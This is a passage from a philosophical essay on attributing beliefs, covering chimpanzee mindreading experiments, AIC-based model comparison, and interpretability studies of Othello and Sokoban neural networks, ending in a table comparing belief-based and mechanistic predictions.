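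Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), working in another laboratory, ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees for *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*. Their subordinates also ended up with more of the hidden food, but this shows little, since the hidden piece is often the only one left once the dominant has taken the other and gone. The important measure is which piece the subordinate goes for first, and on this measure they did not reproduce the original result. Even the animals that tended to go to the hidden food first didn't distinguish barriers that blocked the rival's view from barriers that didn't. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli scored a choice by which piece the animal touched, whereas the original study scored it by where two experimenters agreed the animal seemed to be heading.

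*Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (2007) attributes the conflicting results to the arrangement of the rooms and the food. Spacing affects how intense the competition is, and some ways of competing don't require an animal to consider what its rival sees. If so, a chimpanzee may be able to work out what a rival sees but not use that ability. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, unless researchers can predict which arrangements will bring the ability out.

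Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, replaced the dominant chimpanzee with a human in a booth, who could pull food out of reach if she noticed a theft. In one experiment, the chimpanzees could approach unseen but had to reach through either a clear tunnel or an opaque one. In the other, both tunnels were clear and the human looked away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when opened. The chimpanzees preferred the opaque tunnel and the quiet one. Philosophers often describe the second task as a choice between a quiet and a noisy trapdoor.

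### The logical problem

A subordinate can't observe that a dominant sees the fruit. It can only notice cues, for example that the door was open and the dominant was facing the fruit. From these it can predict what the dominant will do without thinking about its mind, because a dominant that faces food while someone hides it usually goes and takes it. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that in every experiment of this kind, a behaviour-reader can predict behaviour from whatever cue a mindreader uses to infer a mental state. This has become known as the logical problem.

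Replacing one dominant with another doesn't rule out an explanation based on observable behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk imagine a subordinate that thinks "Joe was present and oriented; he will probably go after the food", and that Mary, who wasn't present, probably won't. Further controls would have the same problem, since each uses some observable difference between the conditions. Povinelli and Vonk also think that natural contests over food are the worst place to look for mindreading, because evolution is most likely to have given chimpanzees special behavioural categories for them. Hare and colleagues had chosen such contests because they expected chimpanzees to show their abilities there.

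The sceptics think chimpanzees group different movements into categories such as "threat display" and know what usually follows, rather than learning a separate reflex for each situation. On their view, the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already do this, and only the human line added a system for interpreting the same behaviour in terms of minds. People and chimpanzees would then behave alike in many situations, and people would find it hard not to see mindreading in chimpanzees.

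Povinelli and Vonk also argue that behaviour-reading is simpler, because a mindreader needs both the behavioural category and the mental state it infers from it. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, use simplicity to argue the opposite. They object that a behavioural rule typically covers only some of the experiments, while the single hypothesis that chimpanzees understand seeing covers them all. They add that there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn such a rule.

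### A score for fit and simplicity

To compare these claims, Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, uses a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in the 1970s. Adding an adjustable number, or parameter, to a model never makes it fit existing data worse. But some of the improvement usually comes from fitting accidents in those data, which won't recur in the next batch. Akaike proved, under fairly general assumptions, that subtracting one point per parameter corrects for this on average. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is the resulting estimate of how accurately a model will predict new data:

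AIC score = ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − number of parameters

The first term is called the log-likelihood. Higher scores are better, and only the difference between two models' scores on the same data matters. (Many textbooks multiply the formula by −2, so that lower is better.)

Suppose chimpanzees can try to steal food from a rival through four openings, presented one at a time, 100 times each. They try on 80% of trials with an opaque tunnel, 78% with a quiet door, 30% with a transparent tunnel and 33% with a noisy door. One model has a separate rule for each opening, so it has four rates to estimate. In the other, the chimpanzee considers only whether the rival can detect it, so there are two rates, one for the openings that conceal the thief and one for those that don't. The best estimates of these two rates are the averages, 79% and 31.5%.

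If a model assigns theft a probability p in some condition, and the chimpanzees steal on s trials out of 100, that condition contributes s × ln p + (100 − s) × ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. For the opaque tunnel, the model with four rules has a log-likelihood of 80 × ln 0.80 + 20 × ln 0.20, or −50.04. The model with two rates uses 0.79 instead of 0.80, so its log-likelihood is slightly lower. The table adds up all four conditions and repeats the calculation with thefts through the quiet door at 65% instead of 78%.

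| Thefts at the quiet door | Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | Four separate rules | 4 | −227.24 | −231.24 |
| 78% | "Can the rival detect me?" | 2 | −227.40 | **−229.40** |
| 65% | Four separate rules | 4 | −239.29 | **−243.29** |
| 65% | "Can the rival detect me?" | 2 | −242.24 | −244.24 |

In the first case, the single variable fits only 0.16 worse and has a parameter penalty 2 lower, so it is likely to predict new trials better. In the second case, it fits 2.95 worse, which outweighs the lower penalty, so the separate rules score higher. With the other rates unchanged, the higher-scoring model changes when thefts at the quiet door fall from 68% to 67%.

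In this calculation, "unifies better" means using fewer parameters without losing much fit. The saving is like the one we get by putting thirst between many causes and many effects, but here we can weigh it against the loss in fit. Unlike Morgan's canon, the calculation doesn't depend on whether a state is higher or lower on a psychological scale. Sober thinks simplicity favours attributing beliefs about minds if they give us such a saving.

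However, the score estimates predictive accuracy, and the model that predicts better may not be the true one. The penalty stays the same as the number of trials grows, while the loss in fit grows in proportion. If the original four rates held over 2,000 trials per opening, the single-variable model would lose about 3.3 in fit, and the separate rules would score better. Even then, the chimpanzees might be considering only whether the rival can detect them and be slightly worse at judging noise than line of sight. Sober accepts this and notes that a model everybody knows to be false can be expected to predict better than a true one.

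### Applying the score to real chimpanzees

Sober's own comparison uses the contests over food. His mindreading model has two parameters, namely the probability that the subordinate takes the food if it believes the dominant saw it, and the probability if it believes the dominant did not. His behaviour-reading model has six, a pair for opaque barriers, a pair for transparent barriers and a pair for whether the dominant was present when the food was hidden. The behaviour-reading model therefore scores higher only if its fit is more than 4 points better. Sober doesn't calculate the scores, and he says that neither model need be the best of its kind.

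To estimate these probabilities, he has to assume that the physical situation completely determines what the subordinate believes. Nobody can observe the belief, and different combinations of probabilities could produce the same theft rate. If the subordinate steals 80% of the time, it might always believe that it is safe and act on this belief 80% of the time, or it might believe so 80% of the time and always act on it. Observed theft rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so without some such assumption there is no unique best fit to score.

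The assumption also gives Sober an answer to Povinelli and Vonk's argument from simplicity. A mindreader needs beliefs about behaviour as well as beliefs about minds. But if the door's being open always leads it to believe that the dominant is looking, and this always leads it to believe that the dominant sees, then the model with both kinds of belief has the same two parameters as before. So the mindreader may have more internal states and still take fewer parameters to predict.

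Combining data from different animals can also affect the result. Sober gives the example of a study in which chimpanzees could send food to others without giving up any of their own. As a group, the animals seemed indifferent to others, but two of the six showed possible signs of generosity. AIC may therefore rank one model best for predicting the group and another best for predicting a particular chimpanzee. Similarly, in the contests over food, a mindreading model might score best for the group even if some of the animals follow simple rules.

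### Two tasks and one state

Sober later proposed testing for a correlation between two responses instead of counting parameters, as in the test for a hidden state of thirst in rats. He suggests giving the same chimpanzees both of Melis and colleagues' tasks, which involve different senses, in quick succession. If a chimpanzee has separate rules, "use the opaque tunnel" and "use the quiet door", then following one on a given occasion should not make it more likely to follow the other. If both choices come from a single thought about whether the human will notice, they should be correlated.

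Suppose that on 70% of occasions, a chimpanzee thinks about being noticed. When it does, it makes the safe choice in each task 95% of the time, and when it doesn't, it chooses at random. Overall, it will make the safe choice in each task about 82% of the time. But it will choose the quiet door 87% of the time after choosing the opaque tunnel, and only 59% of the time after choosing the clear one. If it followed a separate, independent rule for each task, it would choose the quiet door about 82% of the time in either case.

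This test works only if the chimpanzee's belief can vary while the situation stays the same. The AIC comparison assumes that the situation fixes the belief, but then the two choices would be uncorrelated even if the chimpanzee were a mindreader. Sober's two arguments therefore rest on incompatible assumptions, though the AIC assumption may be a good enough approximation when beliefs vary only a little.

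A correlation could also come from general alertness, just as the rats' could come from general vigour. Experimenters could check by adding a third choice that has nothing to do with being noticed, such as one between a large and a small piece of food. If the animals that chose the opaque tunnel also picked the large piece more often, general alertness would be the likely explanation.

### Detection without minds

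Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, makes a deeper objection. Sober assumes that a behaviour-reader would have separate rules for tunnels and doors, but it could have a unifying concept too. Andrews suggests "detection", in the sense that litmus paper detects acid, which doesn't imply a mind. A chimpanzee might have learned that it kept food when it was behind a rock and when it suppressed its usual food call, and grouped these as occasions when nobody detected it. It would then choose the opaque tunnel and the quiet door for the same reason, so its choices would be correlated.

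The same objection applies to the worked example. The only variable in the two-rate model is whether the rival can detect the thief, but we could equally well describe it as a model of a chimpanzee that thinks about what its rival sees and hears. Both descriptions have two parameters and give the same probabilities, so their AIC scores are equal. We can use AIC to choose one variable over four rules, but not to decide what the variable is about.

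Andrews thinks the sceptics have made their version of behaviour-reading so powerful that no behaviour could distinguish it from mindreading, because they treat knowledge of behaviour and knowledge of minds as separate. She therefore doesn't conclude that chimpanzees are behaviour-readers. In her view, the concept a chimpanzee uses to group certain kinds of behaviour may itself be a concept of a mental state. She quotes Povinelli and the psychologist Derek Penn, who conceded in 2007 that an animal would genuinely be positing a mental state if it could treat very different behaviours arising from that state as a single class.

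How much this helps depends on what the chimpanzee's variable does. Litmus paper reacts only to what is present, but a subordinate's variable has to register what a particular dominant saw a minute ago, keep that separate from what another dominant saw, and still affect the subordinate's choice while the first dominant is behind a closed door. "Detected" then starts to mean something close to "knows where it is". Hare and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest that a subordinate might "rewind the tape" and act as if the dominant were looking at the hiding now. Such an animal would keep track of what others have and haven't seen, but might not understand that they can see the same thing differently or have false beliefs about it.

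Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, considers such in-between possibilities a weakness of the field. She argues that researchers have trouble saying what the alternatives to full mindreading are, so it is no longer clear what they are trying to find out. Counting parameters shows this problem, since two hypotheses that give every observation the same probability differ only in name until somebody says what else follows from them.

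### What the chimpanzee gains

Clatterbuck (2015), in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, agrees with the sceptics that Sober's use of model selection does not solve the logical problem. She proposes applying model selection to the chimpanzee's own models of other chimpanzees, instead of our models of the chimpanzee. A chimpanzee that has to predict its rivals from limited experience faces much the same problem as a statistician. If it keeps a separate estimate for every situation, it will be misled by accidents in the few cases it has seen. Mindreading gives it a simpler model of others, an advantage that natural selection could favour.

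For example, suppose that when a dominant has had no chance to detect food, it still takes the food 20% of the time. A young chimpanzee has been in five such contests with a barrier and five with a closed door. If it estimates the risk separately for barriers and doors, each estimate will typically be off by about 18 percentage points. If it pools all ten contests, the typical error falls to about 13 points. Pooling also gives it a rough estimate for situations it has never met, such as food under a blanket, which separate estimates would not.

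This answers the complaint that attributing a mental state adds nothing to the behavioural category, because the attribution helps the chimpanzee decide which past experiences are relevant to a new situation. But Andrews's chimpanzee could pool the same experiences under "detection" and make the same predictions, so the advantage supports only some unifying variable, not specifically a mental state. Nor does the advantage show that chimpanzees have the ability, just as the fact that understanding latches would have helped Morgan's dog doesn't show that the dog understood them.

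### Learning from one's own blindfold

Povinelli and Vonk have proposed an experiment, adapted from an idea of Heyes's, that they think could avoid the logical problem. A chimpanzee learns that it can't see with its head in a red bucket but can with its head in a blue one. Later it meets two people, one wearing each bucket, and has to decide whom to beg from. The colours are arbitrary, and the chimpanzee has never watched anyone behave in either bucket, so it has no behavioural regularity to rely on. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it seems to be using its own experience of seeing to work out what someone else sees.

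In a similar experiment with human infants, those who had worn an opaque blindfold were less likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult than those who had worn a trick blindfold they could see through. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) adapted the method for chimpanzees in *The goggles experiment*. The chimpanzees used their own experience when they competed for food, but not when they followed someone's gaze. This resembles the difference between Hare's contests and the older begging experiments, in which chimpanzees often did badly. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues reported that ravens also took account of whether an unseen competitor could see them.

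Andrews had already objected to this kind of test in 2005. A chimpanzee that has worn the red bucket may learn only that one can't do much while wearing it. It would then avoid begging from a person in a red bucket without thinking about what she sees. Penn and Povinelli replied that bumping into things and failing to answer a begging gesture are different effects, so the chimpanzee would still have to connect both with a more general condition that others can share. Andrews thinks this condition could be lack of information, which need not be a mental concept. Both sides now agree that the chimpanzee has a general variable that it learned about from its own case and applies to others, but they disagree about whether to call it mental.

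### False beliefs and ignorance

A rival that has seen nothing is ignorant, while one that saw the fruit before somebody moved it has a false belief. To predict what they will do, a chimpanzee need only expect the ignorant rival to search at random or stay away, but it must expect the rival with the false belief to search in a particular wrong place. In experiments by Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), chimpanzees and six-year-old children played a competitive game for food. The children took account of both ignorance and false belief, but the chimpanzees took account only of ignorance.

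Researchers got a different result when they watched the animals' eyes instead of their choices. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films in which a person saw an object or a costumed character hide in one place, then left or turned away while it moved. When the person came back to search, an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked first. In one film, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either hiding place looked first where the person had last seen the target. In another, 17 of 22 did. The first result could easily be chance (p = 0.10), but the second is less likely to be (p = 0.02). The target had gone by then, so the apes were not looking at where it was. When the researchers replaced the people with moving shapes, the apes no longer looked ahead in this way.

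A behaviour-reader could pass this test by following the rule that people search where they last faced a thing. In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and colleagues made the rule harder to apply by combining the film with a version of the goggles test. The apes first came across a barrier that looked solid from a distance, which some found to be see-through up close and others found to be opaque. They then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while somebody moved and removed an object. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque expected the person to search in the old place.

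This is the hardest result so far for the sceptics' account. Both groups of apes watched the same film, so the difference between them has to come from their experience at the barrier. Andrews's suggestion that the apes learned only "one can't do things behind this" doesn't explain why they expected a search in one particular place. A behaviour-reader would need to learn from its own case that the barrier blocks detection, apply this to the person, and remember where she had last detected the object. It is hard to say what such an animal would lack that a mindreader has, except perhaps an understanding that beliefs can be wrong.

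The evidence is less secure than the reasoning. The 2016 and 2019 studies share most of their researchers and the same method, which measures where apes look before a person acts. When Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four similar tests of false belief on people in 2018, they could not fully reproduce most of the original results. The ape results may still be right, but this is a reason to wait for other laboratories to repeat them. The apes' failure in the competitive game also needs an explanation, since an animal that expects a rival to search in the wrong place should be able to take advantage of the mistake.

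In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye returned to the question of ignorance with an experiment on three bonobos that used cooperation instead of competition. Each bonobo watched someone hide a treat under one of several cups while a human partner either could or could not see. The partner then looked for the treat and gave it to the bonobo if he found it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the partner hadn't seen where the treat was hidden. Chimpanzees had usually done badly in older experiments that required communicating with people, which was why Hare and colleagues had turned to competition.

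The logical problem also applies to this result, since a bonobo could learn to point when its partner's view has been blocked. But that rule would govern when to help someone find food, while the rules for contests govern when to avoid someone who might take it. In Sober's analysis, each new situation like this adds parameters to a list of separate rules, but a model with one variable for what the other individual has seen needs them only for how the animal uses that variable. The evidence comes from three bonobos, some of them unusually experienced with people, and from tests on different animals in different laboratories, so nobody can yet compute the models' scores.

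## Game-playing networks whose workings are known

The dispute about chimpanzees continues partly because nobody can look inside one and see whether it keeps a record of what its rival has seen. Researchers can read and change any number in an artificial neural network, then run it again. These numbers are its weights, which training adjusts and which stay fixed afterwards, and its activations, which it computes from a particular input. Researchers have done this in detail for small networks that play games, including one that predicts moves in Othello and one that solves the puzzle game Sokoban. These two networks are a good test of whether attributing beliefs is still useful to someone who knows the mechanism.

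### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-tile board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not just on the previous move.

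In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each a list of symbols standing for tiles. The lists didn't give the rules or show which tiles are neighbours. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Another network, trained without any games that opened on tile C5, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain the result.

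Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by using probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. These predicted whether each tile was empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a constant and adds up the results. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of tiles, only slightly better than the roughly 27% they misclassified on an untrained network. A probe that was itself a small neural network did much better, misclassifying about 1.7% of tiles in the seventh of the network's eight layers, compared with about 26% in an untrained network.

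*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry that the more complicated probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board state. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, addressed this by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes could read the board accurately by the fourth layer.

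Algebra shows why the labels matter. Suppose the network stores +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and separately stores +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when the two numbers are equal. A linear probe with constants a and b gives a + b or −a − b for black discs, and a − b or b − a for white ones. Each pair averages zero, so no cutoff puts all the black discs on one side and all the white ones on the other. The first linear probes used black and white as labels, so they missed information that the network stored relative to the player about to move.

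### Changing a tile

A probe can find information that a network never uses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a game-playing network to a bird that calls out legal moves in someone's game and has arranged seeds into a copy of the board. To test whether the bird uses the copy, we would want to move a seed and listen for a change in its calls.

Li and colleagues did the equivalent. They picked one tile, such as a white disc at E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there:

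new activations = old activations − α × (gradient of the probe's error)

The error measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, the gradient shows how that error changes with each activation, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers had to repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because the network otherwise used the record of the game to partly restore the tile's original state. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed. In 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its unaltered predictions. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

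The impossible positions are the better evidence, because the network's predictions fitted the altered board even though it can't have been trained on a list of moves leading to any of them. Many different games put a disc of the same colour on the same tile, and that tile can affect whether several moves are legal. The stored tile therefore links the games to the predictions as thirst links a rat's treatments to its responses.

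It is harder to attribute desires to the network. It learned to continue games in which the players moved at random, so it has no tendency to play well. Li and colleagues trained another network on championship games and measured how much each stored tile contributed to a predicted move in both networks. The tiles that mattered in the first network were almost always those that made the move legal, while many others also mattered in the second, as we would expect if it had learned something about strategy. But these are two networks with different training, so the comparison doesn't show the same belief serving two different desires.

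### One board or many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. This account doesn't explain how the network updates the board. A programmer would write a single procedure that works for every tile, starting from the new disc and looking along each of the eight directions for a line of opposing discs to trap.

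*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim research report from 2024, found evidence that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each concerning a small part of it. One such rule might be that if a player has just played A4, the opponent has B4 and the player already has C4, then B4 changes hands. The same arrangement at A5 would need a separate rule. The report's best guess was that the network uses only such rules, though it couldn't rule out a single procedure operating alongside them. A reader replied that a collection of local rules might be close to the best solution possible for a network of this design.

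*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) is consistent with this account, because it reports that linear probes can read the board even from a one-layer network. Such a network has little capacity to replay a game move by move, so it must compute the board some other way.

The local rules are compatible with the network having a representation of the board. They concern how it arrives at the state of a tile, and the edits show that it then uses that state. A person may likewise conclude that it is raining from wet shoes, a sound on the roof or a forecast, without one general method for detecting rain. The rules do limit what we can predict by saying that the network "knows the board", because we would then expect it to be right in every position. Someone who knows the rules can look for positions that no rule covers and predict an error there.

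*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained a range of language models on Othello, compared their internal representations, and claims more direct evidence that they learn the board. Similar representations suggest that the models have learned something in common, but that could be the board or the same local rules, since both come from the game. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games by their starting position and their rules for which moves are legal and how a move changes the board. Researchers can use these games to study a network that has learned two versions in which the same list of moves leads to different boards. If the network kept track of the right board for each version, that would be better evidence of a general ability than one game can provide.

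### The routes of a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, one that carries its activations over from one step to the next, to play the game very well. Like the learner that stores a value for each action, it was trained model-free, with no built-in planner or description of what pushing does. Even so, it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

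Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network of this kind. They trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for both. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the level. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the arrows became more accurate predictions of its later moves.

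Bush and colleagues then altered the agent's plans in 200 levels designed so that it could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. They added the probe's "never" pattern to the activations for squares on the short route, and an arrow pattern at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so in 27.8% of cases, though the rate varied greatly between patterns. In another 200 levels, the same method made the agent push a box along the longer route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

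Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a closely related network and found they could read its routes without probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds to the squares of the level. In many channels, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box, or move, in one particular direction from there.

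They also worked out much of how the routes form. The network first places short segments next to the boxes and targets. Small sets of weights then extend each segment by one square, either in its own direction or, more weakly, around a corner. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can take over. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. The network thus learned part of a model of what pushing does, although its training was model-free.

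Of the 96 channels, 59 carry routes. Wiping what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, and wiping a random 37 of the route channels cut it by 41.3%. Taufeeque and colleagues also changed channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 82.5% with a probe for the same information. For the agent's own movements, it worked 53.2% of the time with the channels and only 20.7% with the probe. The researchers think the probes also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan.

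This is a large part of the mechanism, but not all of it. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and weights in four other networks they had trained separately, but they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the main one. They also can't explain why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes change which route the network picks.

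A follow-up, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), compared networks of different depths. At the start of a level, a four-layer network had more complete plans than a two-layer one, but the smaller network caught up within a few moves, apparently by continuing to plan as it played.

### Why the weights might make belief redundant

A reader may now wonder what beliefs still explain. The argument that they are redundant has five steps.

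1. A network's weights, its design and its inputs together determine its outputs.
2. If we have full mechanistic access, which means that we can observe and alter every weight and activation, we can find any output by running the network.
3. So whatever we can predict by attributing a belief to the network, we can predict at least as accurately from its weights.
4. We should attribute a belief only where doing so predicts or unifies better than a mechanistic description.
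5. So we should not attribute beliefs to a network whose weights we have.

The first two steps are true of both games. But the fifth doesn't follow, because the third is only about prediction, while the fourth also allows attributions that unify. The argument also needs the claim that if we can derive every output from a description, there is nothing left to unify.

In *True Believers*, Dennett uses imaginary Martians to argue that this claim is false. They know all the physics and can calculate what every particle in a person will do. One of them competes with a human at making predictions. Both watch a woman on the telephone learn that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and hear her ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same after a vast calculation, and can't understand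 how the human did it with so little information. A Martian that saw no beliefs would also miss that the husband could have been asked by letter and bought the wine in a different shop, and still have brought it home.

The human can predict moves without knowing most of the details. To run the Sokoban network, we need the whole level, square by square, but if we know only that a corridor is the one way to a target, we can still predict that a competent player will use it. We could also make this prediction from the design stance, by assuming that a trained Sokoban player makes moves that solve levels. Attributing beliefs adds something when the player goes wrong, because one mistaken state may explain several bad moves that a rule describing only good play can't.

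Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns* makes the idea of a pattern more exact. His example is a picture of black and white stripes, made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which some dots have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but we can instead describe the stripes in a few words and list the exceptions. By information theory, the exceptions take about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are wrong. If half are wrong, the description is no shorter than the full list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. We can also shorten a description by tolerating mistakes, and we may reasonably prefer one that is very short and often right.

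Taufeeque and colleagues report that the final part of the Sokoban network, which turns its last activations into a move, has about 800,000 weights. A linear probe with 135 weights could replace it and choose the same action 77.9% of the time. This part of the network can therefore be compressed, but that doesn't favour explaining the network by its beliefs, because the probe doesn't describe what the agent takes to be true.

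### Choosing the right amount of detail

Several philosophers have argued that the most detailed description is often not the best explanation. Hilary Putnam's example, from the 1970s, is a rigid board with a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. To explain this, it is enough to say that the peg and board are rigid and that the peg's diagonal is longer than the round hole's diameter. We could try to deduce the same result from the positions of all the particles in the peg and board, but the simpler explanation applies whether the peg is wood or steel.

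The five separately trained Sokoban networks are like Putnam's pegs made of different materials. Their weights differ, so one network's weights don't explain another's behaviour. But all five extend routes from boxes and targets, and "it is pushing the box round because a wall blocks the direct way" can explain what any of them does. Putnam's example shows that a list of weights is too detailed an explanation, but it doesn't settle whether to replace it with beliefs or with the algorithm, which also covers all five networks and doesn't mention beliefs.

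Stephen Yablo's 1992 principle of proportionality helps with this choice. It holds that a cause should include enough to bring about the effect and no more. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. By this standard, "the network plans to push right here" is often a better cause of a push than the exact activation, since a somewhat higher or lower activation would have had the same result.

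By this principle, the mechanism is sometimes the better explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right and the other right then down. The network's plans for the two routes were nearly equal in strength until a slight difference decided between them. The network does believe both routes are open, but that doesn't explain its choice. The proportional cause is the difference in strength, which a description of the network's beliefs and desires leaves out.

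James Woodward's interventionism offers a test for such claims. On his view, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, provided the change doesn't affect the second by some other path. The experiments on both networks follow this approach. The less successful probes show why the condition matters, because adding a probe's pattern to the activations may disturb channels that have nothing to do with the route. Even a clean intervention establishes only that the state it changes is a cause of the move, not whether to call that state a plan, a belief or a number in channel 13.

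### Kim's reply

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the strongest argument on the other side. Applied to the Sokoban network, it begins with the fact that the activations at one moment are sufficient to cause the next move. Suppose the network's belief that a route is open depends entirely on those activations but isn't identical to them. Then the belief adds nothing to the causing of the move, because the activations are already sufficient. The move could have two sufficient causes, as when two gunmen hit the same victim at once, but it would be very strange if every move did. So the belief either is some physical state or causes nothing.

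Kim would not accept Yablo's answer. He thought of causation as one event producing another, so for him it isn't enough that the move would have been different if the belief had been different. The colour of a warning light also varies with a fault in an engine, but the light doesn't damage anything.

But the argument doesn't exclude a belief that is identical to a physical state, and Kim himself thought that beliefs could be reduced to physical states. On this account, a state counts as the belief if it plays the right causal role, and that state does the causing. This account fits the Sokoban network well, because people who say the network has a plan need only mean that certain activity occurs in its route channels. The account also weakens the redundancy argument because, as Souza Filho argued against Burge, describing a state in other terms doesn't show that the state is missing.

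Kim's argument shows that we shouldn't look for beliefs as something additional to the mechanism. A description in terms of beliefs may still be worth using, because two descriptions of the same cause can differ in how much they unify.

### The same question about people

Suppose neuroscientists could record and simulate every cell in the brain of the woman who goes to the fridge for milk. They could then predict her walk without mentioning milk, and all five steps of the argument would apply to her. On the constitutive reading of the indispensability test, she would lose her beliefs once they finished. That is absurd, so full access to a mechanism can't be enough to show that a system has no beliefs.

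A critic may answer that we have other evidence about people, as Morgan thought we have about our neighbours' motives. The woman can tell us what she believes, and she is like us. These are good reasons to treat her differently from a network, but they don't depend on the weights. The comparison removes one objection to saying that the network has beliefs, but it doesn't show that the network has them.

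Full access to a network also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider this science peculiar because researchers know every part of a network exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still don't understand the system. They compare these researchers to a physicist who could see and move every particle, which is roughly the position of Dennett's Martian. Taufeeque and colleagues had all the weights of their Sokoban network by 2024 but still had to discover what its channels do.

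Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical process that carries out the algorithm. For a neural network, we know almost everything about the physical process but often little about the goal or the algorithm. They think an explanation should compress what it explains, but that compression isn't enough, since a zip file doesn't help anyone understand its contents. They also distinguish explanations that only give the same outputs as the network from those whose intermediate steps match the network's own.

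"Mechanistic description" can therefore mean two things in the redundancy argument: the list of weights, or the algorithm that Taufeeque and colleagues recovered. The weights predict perfectly but unify very little. The algorithm unifies a great deal, but it predicts imperfectly and already refers to walls, boxes and routes. For example, they labelled a channel "box right" because of where a box would go. The mechanistic description that competes best with attributions of belief is thus partly a description of what the network represents.

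### One push of a box

When the Sokoban network pushes a box along a certain route, we might explain the push by saying that the network takes the route to be open and wants a short solution. The table compares this explanation with the one based on channels, using four of the situations that Taufeeque and colleagues describe.

| Situation | Belief and desire predict | The channels predict | Result |
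|---|---|---|---|
| A wall blocks the route, but the researchers make its negative signal positive | a plan through the wall, since the network now takes it to be open | a plan through the wall, since nothing erases it | a plan through the wall |
| The route is open, but the level is 40 squares wide | the network uses the route | the signal fades along the way | the network fails |
| Two routes are open, and the researchers start the network with both plans nearly complete | the shorter route (7 squares) | the route whose signal arrives more strongly, which is the longer one (13 squares) | the longer route |
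| Several boxes need pushing | the network may switch between boxes if this saves steps | nothing definite | it sometimes switches between boxes and saves steps |

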